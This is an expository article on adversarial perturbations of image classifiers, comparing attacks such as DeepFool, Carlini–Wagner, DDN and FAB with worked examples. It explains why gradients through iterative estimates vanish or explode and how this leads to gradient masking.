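# Iterative estimates of adversarial perturbations, and the vanishing or exploding gradients they can cause

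## What is estimated, and why a defence needs its gradient

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In the usual demonstrations the classifier is a neural network, the input is a photograph, and the change is too faint for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each pixel in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

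An adversarial perturbation has a size (how far the input must move before the network's answer changes) and a direction (which way it must move). No general formula gives either for a deep network, so researchers estimate them with a search that evaluates the network again at each step. The search itself is mostly unproblematic, but differentiating its result can cause difficulties, because the derivative may be a product of many factors, and long products tend to shrink towards zero or grow towards infinity.

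### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two measures of how safely an input lies on its own side of that boundary. The logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score (class scores are often called logits). The input margin is the distance from the input to the nearest point of the decision boundary, which is also the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Both margins are zero on the boundary, but away from it a large value of one does not guarantee a large value of the other.

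Distance depends on the choice of norm. The l2 norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an l-infinity limit of 0.1 allows every pixel of an image to change by up to 0.1 at once. Neither norm matches human sight very well. Most people can't see when a whole picture has shifted by one pixel, but the shift can produce a large l2 distance, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends the norms on the more modest grounds that they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

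### The linear case

There is one kind of classifier for which the input margin needs no search. Suppose that there are two classes and that a single score f(x) = w·x separates them, a positive value meaning one class and a negative value the other. Take w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). The score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The decision boundary is the line on which w·x = 0, and the shortest way to it runs straight against w. Each unit of movement in that direction lowers the score by the l2 norm of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is

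|f(x)| / ‖w‖ = 10 / 5 = 2.

Moving 2 units against w means subtracting (1.2, 1.6), so the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write this perturbation in general form as −f(x)·w / ‖w‖², which gives both its size and its direction.

For any norm, the distance to a linear boundary is the score's absolute value divided by the dual norm of w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value of |w·δ|, the change in the score, over all perturbations δ of size at most 1. The l2 norm is its own dual, which is why the divisor above was the l2 norm of w. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. In the l-infinity norm, the example input is therefore 10 / (3 + 4) ≈ 1.43 from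 the boundary, and the best perturbation lowers both coordinates by that amount.

The difference between the two norms is small in two dimensions but large in many. Suppose there are 10,000 input coordinates, each with a weight of 0.01, and the score is again 10. The l2 norm of the weights is 1 and their l1 norm is 100, so the boundary is 10 away in l2 distance but only 0.1 away in l-infinity distance. Both distances are to the same boundary point, since 10,000 changes of 0.1 have a combined l2 length of 10. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. Even with a linear function, many individually negligible changes to the input add up to a large change in the score.

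Dividing w by 100 reduces the score from 10 to 0.1 and the input gradient (the derivative of the score with respect to the input) from (3, 4) to (0.03, 0.04). The distance is still 2, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, and the nearest boundary point is still (0.8, −0.6). Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, note the same invariance for any positive rescaling of a linear classifier. A defender can therefore multiply the logit margin by any positive factor without moving the boundary, so a tiny input gradient is not by itself a sign of robustness.

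### Why a deep network needs a search

The formula works because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. A deep network's slope changes from place to place, so dividing the score by the slope at x gives the right distance only if the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero) divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the linear formula gives the true distance when the computed boundary is no farther from x than the edge of the region containing x. When the edge is closer, the nearest boundary point may lie in another region, where the slope is different.

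Computing the exact input margin of a deep network is generally intractable, so *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses an upper bound instead. Any perturbation that changes the network's answer gives an upper bound, because the boundary cannot be farther away than a point beyond it. Failing to find such a perturbation does not give a lower bound, because the search may have been poor. A lower bound requires what Zhao calls a certificate, a mathematical proof that no point within some radius changes the answer.

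The simplest search takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method. It starts from the loss, the number that training tries to lower and that is high when the answer is wrong, and moves every coordinate by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

For the linear example with ε = 1, the method moves (2, 1) to (1, 0), where the score is 3 and the answer is unchanged. With ε = 1.5 it reaches (0.5, −0.5), where the score is −0.5 and the answer flips, as expected, because 1.5 exceeds the distance of 1.43. For a linear score, this step is the worst possible perturbation within its l-infinity limit. A logistic regression model (a linear score turned into a probability) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong at ε = 0.25, on pixels running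 from 0 to 1. For deep networks the step is only an approximation, but it often does damage. At the same ε, it made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard strong attack. At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current point, moves a short distance by the sign rule, and projects the result back into a fixed ball around the original input. With the l-infinity norm the ball is a box, so projecting means clipping every coordinate that is more than ε from its original value. The final point is not guaranteed to be the worst in the ball, but there is empirical evidence that it is usually close. For each of several test images, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting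 points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. A much worse point could still exist, but gradient-based search seems unlikely to find it.

Both methods fix the perturbation's size in advance and look for its direction. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.) instead applies the linear formula repeatedly until the predicted class changes, so it also returns a size.

### Backpropagation and long products

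Every one of these methods relies on backpropagation, the standard procedure for differentiating a network. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate. Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is the weight matrix with each row scaled by the slope of the nonlinear function at that coordinate. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) writes out the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's outputs for a network of L layers:

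(derivative of the loss with respect to the last layer's outputs) · J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J_2.

Multiplying this by J_1 gives the input gradient. Multiplying it instead by the derivative of the first layer's outputs with respect to that layer's weights gives the weight gradient, which training uses to update those weights.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each factor multiplies the length of the gradient by a constant c. After k layers the gradient has changed by a factor of c^k, an estimate that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reaches by counting terms in the chain rule. Over 20 layers, c = 0.7 gives a factor of about 0.0008 (a vanishing gradient) and c = 1.3 gives about 190 (an exploding gradient). No single layer has to be extreme for either to happen, but at this depth the typical factor has to be clearly below or above 1, since twenty factors of 0.99 still leave about 82%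 of the gradient. Real Jacobians are matrices, and one matrix can shrink some directions while stretching others, so a product can vanish in one direction and explode in another. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore tracks the largest stretch, and distinguishes networks in which it changes exponentially with depth from those in which it changes more slowly.

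In ordinary training, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a vanishing gradient stops the early layers from learning, while an exploding one makes the weight updates so large that the loss blows up. The gradient's size depends heavily on the choice of nonlinear function. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in older networks, has a slope of at most 1/4, so over 20 layers it contributes a factor below one in a trillion unless large weights compensate. A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 wherever its input is positive.

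Vanishing and exploding gradients were a known problem before adversarial examples were studied. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) traces the problem to a 1994 paper by Bengio and others. A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly to a sequence, much as an iterative estimate applies the same update repeatedly to an input. Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping, which shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. Clipping keeps exploding gradients from wrecking the weights but does nothing for vanishing ones, so they added a separate soft constraint during training.

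### Who needs the derivative of an estimate

An iterative attack can be run without differentiating through its steps. Each step of projected gradient descent computes a new input gradient at the current point, uses it, and discards it. Twenty steps on a 20-layer network therefore involve 20 separate products of 20 Jacobians each, rather than one long product through all the steps.

The same holds for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs perturbed against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues run the attack, treat the perturbed input it returns as ordinary data, and take the weight gradient of the loss there. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, an attack of T steps raises the number of forward and backward passes per training update from one to T + 1, but the method does not differentiate through those steps. The weight gradient therefore leaves out how the attack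 would react to a change in the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so training on their attack cannot account for this reaction. They also tried perturbations that let training account for it, such as adding the scaled gradient without taking its sign, but found them much less useful for regularising the network.

To enlarge the input margin directly, *Deep Defense* (2018) and its successor by Yan and colleagues put the estimated size of the perturbation into the training objective, so training needs the gradient of that size with respect to the weights. In the linear example, the distance is w·x / ‖w‖, and its derivative with respect to w is (0.16, −0.12). This vector is perpendicular to w = (3, 4) because lengthening w doesn't change the distance; the boundary moves away from x only when w changes direction. The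 weight gradient of the score is x = (2, 1), which points mostly along w, so following it would mostly lengthen w, which raises the score but not the distance.

When the size comes from several steps of search, the obvious way to get its weight gradient is unrolling, which treats the steps as layers of one deep computation and differentiates through all of them. Each step then adds a Jacobian to the product. Unrolling also takes memory, because backpropagation has to keep every intermediate point. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) compares this memory use with that of the alternative, carrying derivatives forward alongside the steps. Whether a defender must unroll depends on which part of the estimate the objective uses. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) distinguishes the value of a minimum from its solution. Envelope theorems give the derivative of the value,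 while differentiating the solution requires the more general implicit function theorem. The size of the smallest perturbation is a value and its direction is a solution, so the size should be easier to differentiate.

Someone testing a finished defence may also need a derivative. Some defences iterate on the input when they are in use, for instance by running several rounds of processing to remove a possible perturbation before classification. The weights are fixed at this stage, but to attack the whole system by gradient, the tester needs the derivative of the final scores with respect to the original input, and that derivative passes through every round. Mucsányi and colleagues describe such a defence, once unrolled, as an extremely deep network, whose depth can cause vanishing and exploding gradients.

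If the weight gradient vanishes, the defender gets little or nothing from the extra term in the training objective and will probably notice that robustness has not improved. A vanished input gradient can instead mislead a tester, who sees the attack fail and may conclude that the defence works even though adversarial perturbations still exist. This is called gradient masking.

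## How multi-step methods find the size and direction

How severely the gradients vanish or explode depends on what each step of a search does. DeepFool is the easiest search to follow because it only repeats the linear formula.

### DeepFool step by step

Suppose again that the sign of a single score f separates two classes. At the current point x, DeepFool computes f and its input gradient g, assumes that the score keeps this slope everywhere, and moves to the nearest point where the score would then be zero:

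x − f(x) · g / ‖g‖².

The move has length |f(x)| / ‖g‖, from the linear distance formula. If the move changes the predicted class, the search stops. Otherwise, it computes f and g at the new point and moves again. The estimated perturbation is the sum of the moves, and its length is the estimated input margin.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify this procedure as Newton's method, which finds where a function is zero by following its tangents, applied to one equation with many unknowns. Such an equation usually has infinitely many solutions, which here are the points of the decision boundary. Newton's method finds one of them without looking for the nearest. The researchers therefore call the search greedy and do not guarantee the smallest perturbation, although they found very small ones in practice. The steps can also converge to the boundary without crossing it, so the researchers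 multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

With more than two classes, the original class has a boundary with each rival class. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the rival's score and the original class's score by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then moves towards the rival with the smallest estimate, which may not be the rival with the highest score. Suppose rival A is 1 point behind the original class and the gradient difference has norm 1, while rival B is 2 points behind and the norm is 4. A has the higher score, but its linearised boundary is 1 away and B's is only 0.5 away, so DeepFool moves towards B. It repeats the comparison at every step, so the target can change.

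### An example with a curved boundary

For example, the score f = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 has an elliptical decision boundary around the origin. The input (2, 1) lies outside it, with a score of 4. The gradient there is (4, 8), whose squared norm is 80, so the first move is −4 · (4, 8) / 80 = (−0.2, −0.4), with length 0.447. The table shows three steps of the search and compares the result with the true nearest boundary point. All the moves reduce both coordinates, and the direction column omits the minus signs.

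| | Point | Score | Distance from (2, 1) | Direction from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | (1.800, 0.600) | 0.68 | 0.447 | (0.45, 0.89) |
| After step 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.04 | 0.559 | (0.48, 0.88) |
| After step 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.0001 | 0.566 | (0.48, 0.88) |
| Nearest boundary point | (1.665, 0.554) | 0 | 0.558 | (0.60, 0.80) |

The first step underestimates the distance by 20%, but after three steps the estimate is only 1.5% too large. The direction improves much less, from 10 degrees off after one step to 8 degrees off after three. More steps would not help, because the search has almost reached the boundary.

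DeepFool's direction stays wrong because its first step, which covers about four fifths of the distance, follows the gradient at the input. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path must follow the gradient at the boundary. When the boundary is curved, that gradient points in a different direction from the one at the input. DeepFool's final perturbation meets the boundary at about 12 degrees off a right angle.

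Missing the nearest boundary point affects the size less than the direction, because the distance to the boundary is at its minimum there and changes little for boundary points close by. If the boundary were flat, an 8-degree error in direction would lengthen the path by only 1%. DeepFool can therefore estimate the size well even when its direction is mediocre, which suits a defence that uses only the size.

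The example also shows why the factor of 1.02 is necessary. The score curves upwards everywhere, so each tangent reaches zero before the score does, and every step ends slightly outside the ellipse. After three steps the score is still positive, so the class has not changed. Multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 moves the point to (1.722, 0.494), which is 0.577 from the starting point and has a score of about −0.06.

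### Methods that look for the nearest point

Nothing in DeepFool pulls the search back towards the original input. Several later methods add such a pull.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put it in the objective. In the version that accepts any wrong answer, their attack uses gradient descent to minimise

‖δ‖² + c · max(logit margin at x + δ, 0),

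where δ is the perturbation and c is a positive weight. The first term penalises size. The second penalises failure, and is zero once the class has changed.

In the linear example from the previous section, the score was 10 and fell by 5 for each unit of movement, so the boundary was 2 away. For a perturbation of length s in the best direction, the attacker minimizes s² + c · max(10 − 5s, 0). With c = 0.4, the minimum is at s = 1, halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. With c = 0.8, the minimum is at s = 2, on the boundary, and stays there for every larger c. If the defender divides the score by 100, the attacker needs a c of 80 instead of 0.8.

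Gradient descent works poorly when c is very large. The first steps then follow whichever direction lowers the second term fastest, regardless of the perturbation's size, and the search can end at a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the whole descent repeatedly, using binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. In their tests, this choice gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

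The search over c is expensive and hard to avoid. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images of handwritten digits. Their own attack, known as DDN, has no such weight. It takes the direction from the gradient of the loss and adjusts the size by trial and error. At each step it

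1. scales the gradient to a fixed length and adds it to the perturbation,
2. makes the permitted size 5% smaller if the current point already fools the network, and 5% larger if it does not,
3. rescales the perturbation to the permitted size.

In the linear example, the direction is right from the start, so only the size has to change. The permitted size begins at 1 and grows for 15 steps to 2.08, where the class changes. It then alternates between the two sides of the boundary (1.97, 2.07, 1.97, 2.07 and so on). Each pair of steps multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the smallest successful size falls slowly towards 2. On a curved boundary, the direction also keeps turning during these steps. It settles when the gradient lines up with the perturbation, which means the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, a condition that DeepFool's end point failed.

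The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), is closest to DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it uses a linearised boundary, but it projects both the current point and the original input onto that boundary. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections.

The ellipse example shows how much the second projection can help. After DeepFool's first step, the gradient at (1.8, 0.6) is (3.6, 4.8). Projecting the current point onto the linearised boundary gives DeepFool's second step. Projecting the original input (2, 1) onto the same line instead gives a distance of 0.553 and a direction of (0.60, 0.80), which are almost exactly correct. This example makes the method look better than it generally is, because the linearisation is reliable only near the current point, and the original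 input may be far away. Croce and Hein therefore limit the second projection's weight to 0.1 or less.

FAB also continues after crossing the boundary. It moves the point a tenth of the way back to the original input and starts again, so that over many steps it follows the boundary towards that input. At the end, it evaluates a few more points on the line between the best point and the original input to find a closer crossing.

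The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, starts from an input that the network already classifies differently from the original, such as another image from the dataset. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point on the decision boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem to get as close to the original as possible while staying on a linear approximation of the boundary, within the valid pixel range and within a maximum step length. The method needs no weight like c, and it computes gradients only near the boundary, where they are most likely to be informative.

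### Why success gives an upper bound

Any of these methods may miss the nearest boundary point, but the size of a perturbation that changes the predicted class is still an upper bound on the input margin. The scores change continuously along the straight line from the original input to the perturbed one. The original class has the highest score at the start of the line but not at the end, so somewhere on the line it ties with another class for the highest score, and that point is on the decision boundary.

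The argument holds only if the perturbation changes the class. DeepFool's first step on the ellipse had a length of 0.447, less than the true distance, and the point it reached still belonged to the original class. A search that stops early can therefore underestimate the distance as well as overestimate it. For this reason, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* uses only successful perturbations in its measurements. When DeepFool fails on an image, the paper's procedure adds random noise and tries again until it succeeds.

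Upper bounds are also easy to combine, since the smallest of several is still an upper bound. Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The perturbations had an average l2 size of 4.96 for DeepFool, 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation for each image lowered the average to 1.69, because the other two attacks found smaller perturbations than DDN on many images. Without a lower bound, we can't tell how far 1.69 is from the true average.

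A weak search makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that, in the l2 norm and averaged over five size limits and six networks, 56.1% of test images survived DeepFool, but only 35.6% survived FAB with 100 restarts.

### Step counts and accuracy

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool typically fooled the network in fewer than three steps. For one small digit classifier, it took 110 milliseconds per image, while an earlier method based on penalised optimisation took more than four seconds and produced slightly larger perturbations. The fast gradient sign method took only 20 milliseconds, but its perturbations were five times as large as DeepFool's.

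Three steps is not a safe assumption for every network or implementation. Rony and colleagues counted gradient computations on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Each cell gives the average l2 size of the successful perturbations, followed by the average number of gradient computations.

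| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 rounds of up to 10,000 steps | 1.40; 54,007 | 0.154; 36,009 | 0.469; 21,309 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46; 100 | 0.150; 100 | 0.383; 100 |
| DeepFool, up to 100 steps | 1.97; 98 | 0.180; 25 | 0.380; 41 |

DDN matched or came close to Carlini–Wagner with a few hundred times fewer gradient computations, so 1,000 ImageNet images took ten minutes instead of 35 hours. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST images, but on ImageNet its median perturbation (0.27) was smaller than DDN's (0.32).

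Carlini and Wagner had measured a much larger gap on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design. Their attack averaged 0.17 and DeepFool averaged 0.85, almost five times DeepFool's 0.18 in the table. The figure for their attack is nearly the same in both papers, so the networks were probably similar, and the gap probably differs because the papers used different implementations of DeepFool.

Brendel and colleagues tuned every attack's settings separately for each network, which makes theirs one of the more careful early comparisons. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the median l2 size of the perturbation was 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner, 1.59 for DDN and 1.15 for their own attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three were almost equal, at 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72. The choice of search method seems to matter most on networks whose gradients are hard to use.

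A more recent benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), covers far more attacks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Each attack's score measures how close its perturbations came to the smallest found by any of the attacks, and 100% means it always matched the smallest. On CIFAR-10 with the l2 norm, DDN and a version of projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size tied for first, averaging 92.9% over one ordinary and four defended networks. DDN was also first on ImageNet. Neither Carlini–Wagner nor FAB made the top five on either dataset.

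DeepFool ranked near the bottom on CIFAR-10, with 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another. This fits its design, since it stops when it first crosses the decision boundary and leaves most of its budget unused. It averaged about 255 gradient computations in the better library, so a defender can't assume that a few steps will be enough on a defended network.

The Brendel–Bethge attack scored even lower, at 30.9%, but that score is weak evidence about the algorithm itself. The tested implementation found an adversarial perturbation of any size for only 38% of images, although the method is supposed to start from one. It also averaged 36 backward passes, which suggests that most runs ended before the walk along the boundary had properly begun. Cinà and colleagues found several such implementation problems. In the l1 norm, for example, one attack scored 90.9% in one library but about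 26% in another, mainly because the second library restarted it five times and used up the budget.

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) generalise DeepFool into a family of attacks that aim for better l2 accuracy while still needing little computation. They did this because existing methods either needed a lot of computation or were not very accurate.

### When the input gradient is too small to use

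All of these searches depend on the input gradient, which can be almost zero when the model classifies the input confidently. The usual cause is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Once the correct class has a probability close to 1, that probability is saturated, meaning that further changes in the scores hardly affect it.

A one-dimensional example shows how a step can be far too short or far too long. Let the logit margin be 2x, so that the boundary is at x = 0. The difference between the two classes' probabilities is then tanh(x), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. At x = 3 its value is 0.995 and its slope is 0.0099. Gradient descent on this difference with a fixed rate of 0.1 moves by only about 0.001. DeepFool divides the value by the slope, moves by 101, and lands at −98. The class has changed, so it stops and returns a distance of 101. This is a correct upper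 bound, but it is useless because the input is only 3 from the boundary.

If DeepFool uses the logit margin instead, the value is 6, the slope is 2, and the step is exactly 3. The boundary is the same in both cases, so the whole error comes from the choice of score.

Carlini and Wagner measured this effect in real networks. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability) averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million. A fixed c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary. Cross-entropy also gave the worst perturbations of the seven objectives they compared, about three times as large as the best. Their attack therefore uses the logit margin.

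DDN uses cross-entropy, but it scales every gradient to the same length, and nearly all the top attacks in *AttackBench* do something similar. The sign rule in projected gradient descent has the same effect. Scaling can make a tiny gradient usable, but it can't recover one that the computer has rounded to zero.

Defensive distillation produced this situation. It trains a network with a softmax that divides the scores by a constant such as 100, then removes the division when the network is in use. The scores are then about 100 times larger than normal, so the gradients of the probabilities are usually zero in 32-bit arithmetic. According to Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool and several other attacks failed for this reason, while their own attack succeeded on every image.

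Croce and Hein report a similar case, in which projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss left a CIFAR-10 network with 90.2% accuracy. When they divided the network's scores by a million, which doesn't change its answers, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling, because it uses differences between scores, so a constant factor in the scores cancels out of its steps.

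Saturation also depends on where the search starts. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, found that after very long training, points far from the boundary increasingly had vanishingly small loss gradients, many of which were computed as exactly zero. The fast gradient sign method then became much less effective at finding the boundary from those points. The Brendel–Bethge attack largely avoids the problem by starting its gradient steps at the boundary.

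Using the logit margin removes only the saturation that the softmax causes. The margin can still level off far from the boundary, for instance when units inside the network saturate. Its value then stays large while its gradient shrinks, and rescaling the scores doesn't help. DeepFool again divides by a number near zero. A defender who unrolls the attack also needs the derivative of DeepFool's step, which divides by the square of that number.

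## Why gradients through the steps vanish or explode

A step that works well for an attacker can still have a derivative that is useless to a defender. When a defender unrolls a search, each step takes the current point x_k and the network's weights and returns the next point. A change in the weights moves that next point in two ways: it alters the step itself, and it alters the point from which the step starts. If D_k is the derivative of x_k with respect to the weights, then

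D_(k+1) = J_k · D_k + C_k.

Here J_k is the step's Jacobian, and C_k is the direct effect of the weights on the step for a fixed x_k. D_0 is zero because the original input doesn't depend on the weights.

Applying this rule repeatedly gives a sum with one term per step. Each term is the direct effect of one step multiplied by the Jacobians of all later steps. Pascanu and colleagues write the gradient of a recurrent network as the same kind of sum. The terms from early steps contain the longest products, so they can vanish or explode while those from late steps stay moderate.

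### Plain gradient steps

The simplest attack moves a short way up the gradient of the loss L:

x_(k+1) = x_k + a · ∇L(x_k),

where a is the rate. The Jacobian of this step is I + aH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, the step multiplies a small displacement by 1 + ah. With a = 0.1 and h = 2 the factor is 1.2, and 40 steps multiply the displacement by about 1,470. With h = −2 the factor is 0.8, and 40 steps leave only 0.00013 of it. Where the loss curves upwards, the slope is steeper higher up, so the higher of two nearby points climbs faster and the gap between them widens.

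Smaller steps don't help if the attack takes proportionally more of them. Halving the rate and doubling the number of steps gives 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,050, which is slightly worse.

Each step of a descending search has the Jacobian I − aH. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) derived products of these Jacobians in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. They studied trained optimisation rules, and their simplest case was gradient descent with only the learning rate trained. The derivative of the final loss with respect to that rate can grow exponentially with the number of steps if I − aH has an eigenvalue larger than 1. Their derivation of this growth assumes a constant Hessian, but they also observed exponential growth in practice when the Hessian varied.

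The same factors appear in derivatives with respect to an input. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (Sofer, Shaked and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far a small change to the input of an iterative solver can move its output. For a solver based on gradient steps, the bound is a sum over steps, and each term contains the product of the largest factors by which the later steps can stretch a change.

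### DeepFool steps

DeepFool moves from x to x − f·g/‖g‖², where f is the score and g is its input gradient. The product rule gives the Jacobian

J = I − g gᵀ/‖g‖² − f · (H/‖g‖² − 2g gᵀH/‖g‖⁴),

where gᵀ is g written as a row and H is now the Hessian of the score. The second term comes from the change in f as x moves, and the bracket comes from the change in g.

On the decision boundary f is zero, so only I − g gᵀ/‖g‖² remains. This matrix is a projection that removes the part of a displacement along g and keeps the rest. If the boundary is flat, moving the starting point straight towards it doesn't change where the step lands, while moving the starting point parallel to the boundary moves the landing point by the same amount.

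Away from the boundary, the curvature term matters too. The bracket equals (I − 2g gᵀ/‖g‖²) · H/‖g‖², and the matrix in front of H is a reflection, which preserves lengths. The curvature term therefore stretches a displacement by at most

|f| · ‖H‖ / ‖g‖²,

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in absolute value. This is the length of the step, |f|/‖g‖, multiplied by ‖H‖/‖g‖, the greatest rate at which the gradient can change relative to its own size. It is roughly the fraction by which the gradient could change over the length of the step. When the fraction is small, the linear approximation is good and the Jacobian is close to a projection. When it is far above 1, the Jacobian is large.

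Gradients explode only if the score has levelled off, so that f is still large but g is small, and the curvature is large compared with g². A small g alone is not enough, because multiplying the score by 0.01 shrinks f, g and H by the same factor, which cancels.

The ellipse from the previous section is a mild case. At the starting point (2, 1), f is 4, ‖H‖ is 8 and ‖g‖² is 80, so the curvature term has size 0.4. The complete Jacobian of the first step multiplies the length of any displacement by at most 0.85. After three steps, the product of the Jacobians shrinks displacements in one direction to about 0.0003 of their length and in another to 0.78, so only one of the two directions vanishes and neither explodes.

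### A worked example that converges or explodes

Take the score f = tanh(x) from the previous section, which has its boundary at x = 0 and levels off on both sides. In one dimension, the first two terms of the Jacobian cancel, and the curvature term becomes

f · f″ / (f′)² = 1 − cosh(2x).

This is zero at the boundary, −2.8 at x = 1 and about −201 at x = 3. DeepFool would normally stop after one step, because that step already crosses the boundary. The table shows the steps without early stopping. Each product is the derivative of the current point with respect to the starting point.

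| Steps | Point, starting from 1 | Product | Point, starting from 1.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.81 | −2.8 | −1.53 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 4.5 | 3.82 | 44 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −1.6 | −517 | −46,000 |
| 4 | 0.00007 | 0.007 | division by zero | |

When the search starts at 1, each step overshoots by less than the one before, and the search converges. Starting at 1.2 makes each step overshoot by more, and the third step lands at −517. The slope there is too small for standard floating-point numbers, so a computer rounds it to zero and the fourth step fails.

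The two kinds of behaviour meet at about 1.089. A search that starts exactly there alternates between 1.089 and −1.089 forever, and each step multiplies the derivative by about −3.5. A search that starts slightly closer to the boundary converges, but the derivative still grows while the search stays near this cycle. From 1.08, the derivative reaches 44 after the fourth step, then falls to 0.03 by the sixth.

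Pascanu and colleagues describe the same situation in recurrent networks. They divide the possible states into basins of attraction, each containing the starting points that lead to the same final state. If a tiny change moves the state across the border between two basins, the final state changes a lot, so the gradient must be very large. In the example, the border is at 1.089.

With the logit margin 2x, DeepFool instead reaches the boundary in a single step, whose derivative is zero because the margin has no curvature.

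### When a vanishing product is harmless

A defender wants the derivative with respect to the weights, but the table doesn't show it. Suppose the classifier is f = tanh(x − b), where b is its only weight, sets the position of the boundary, and is currently 0. The boundary moves as far as b does, so the correct derivative of the boundary point with respect to b is 1.

Moving the input and the boundary together by some amount moves every point of the search by the same amount. The derivative with respect to the starting point and the derivative with respect to b therefore add up to 1. If P is the product in the table, the unrolled weight gradient is

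1 − P.

When P vanishes, this gradient is correct. Starting from x = 1, the gradient is 0.993 after four steps, because the search has nearly converged and its result barely depends on where it started. But after three steps it is 2.6, although the point is only 0.05 from the boundary. Starting from x = 1.2, it is −43 after two steps, so a defender who followed it would move the boundary the wrong way.

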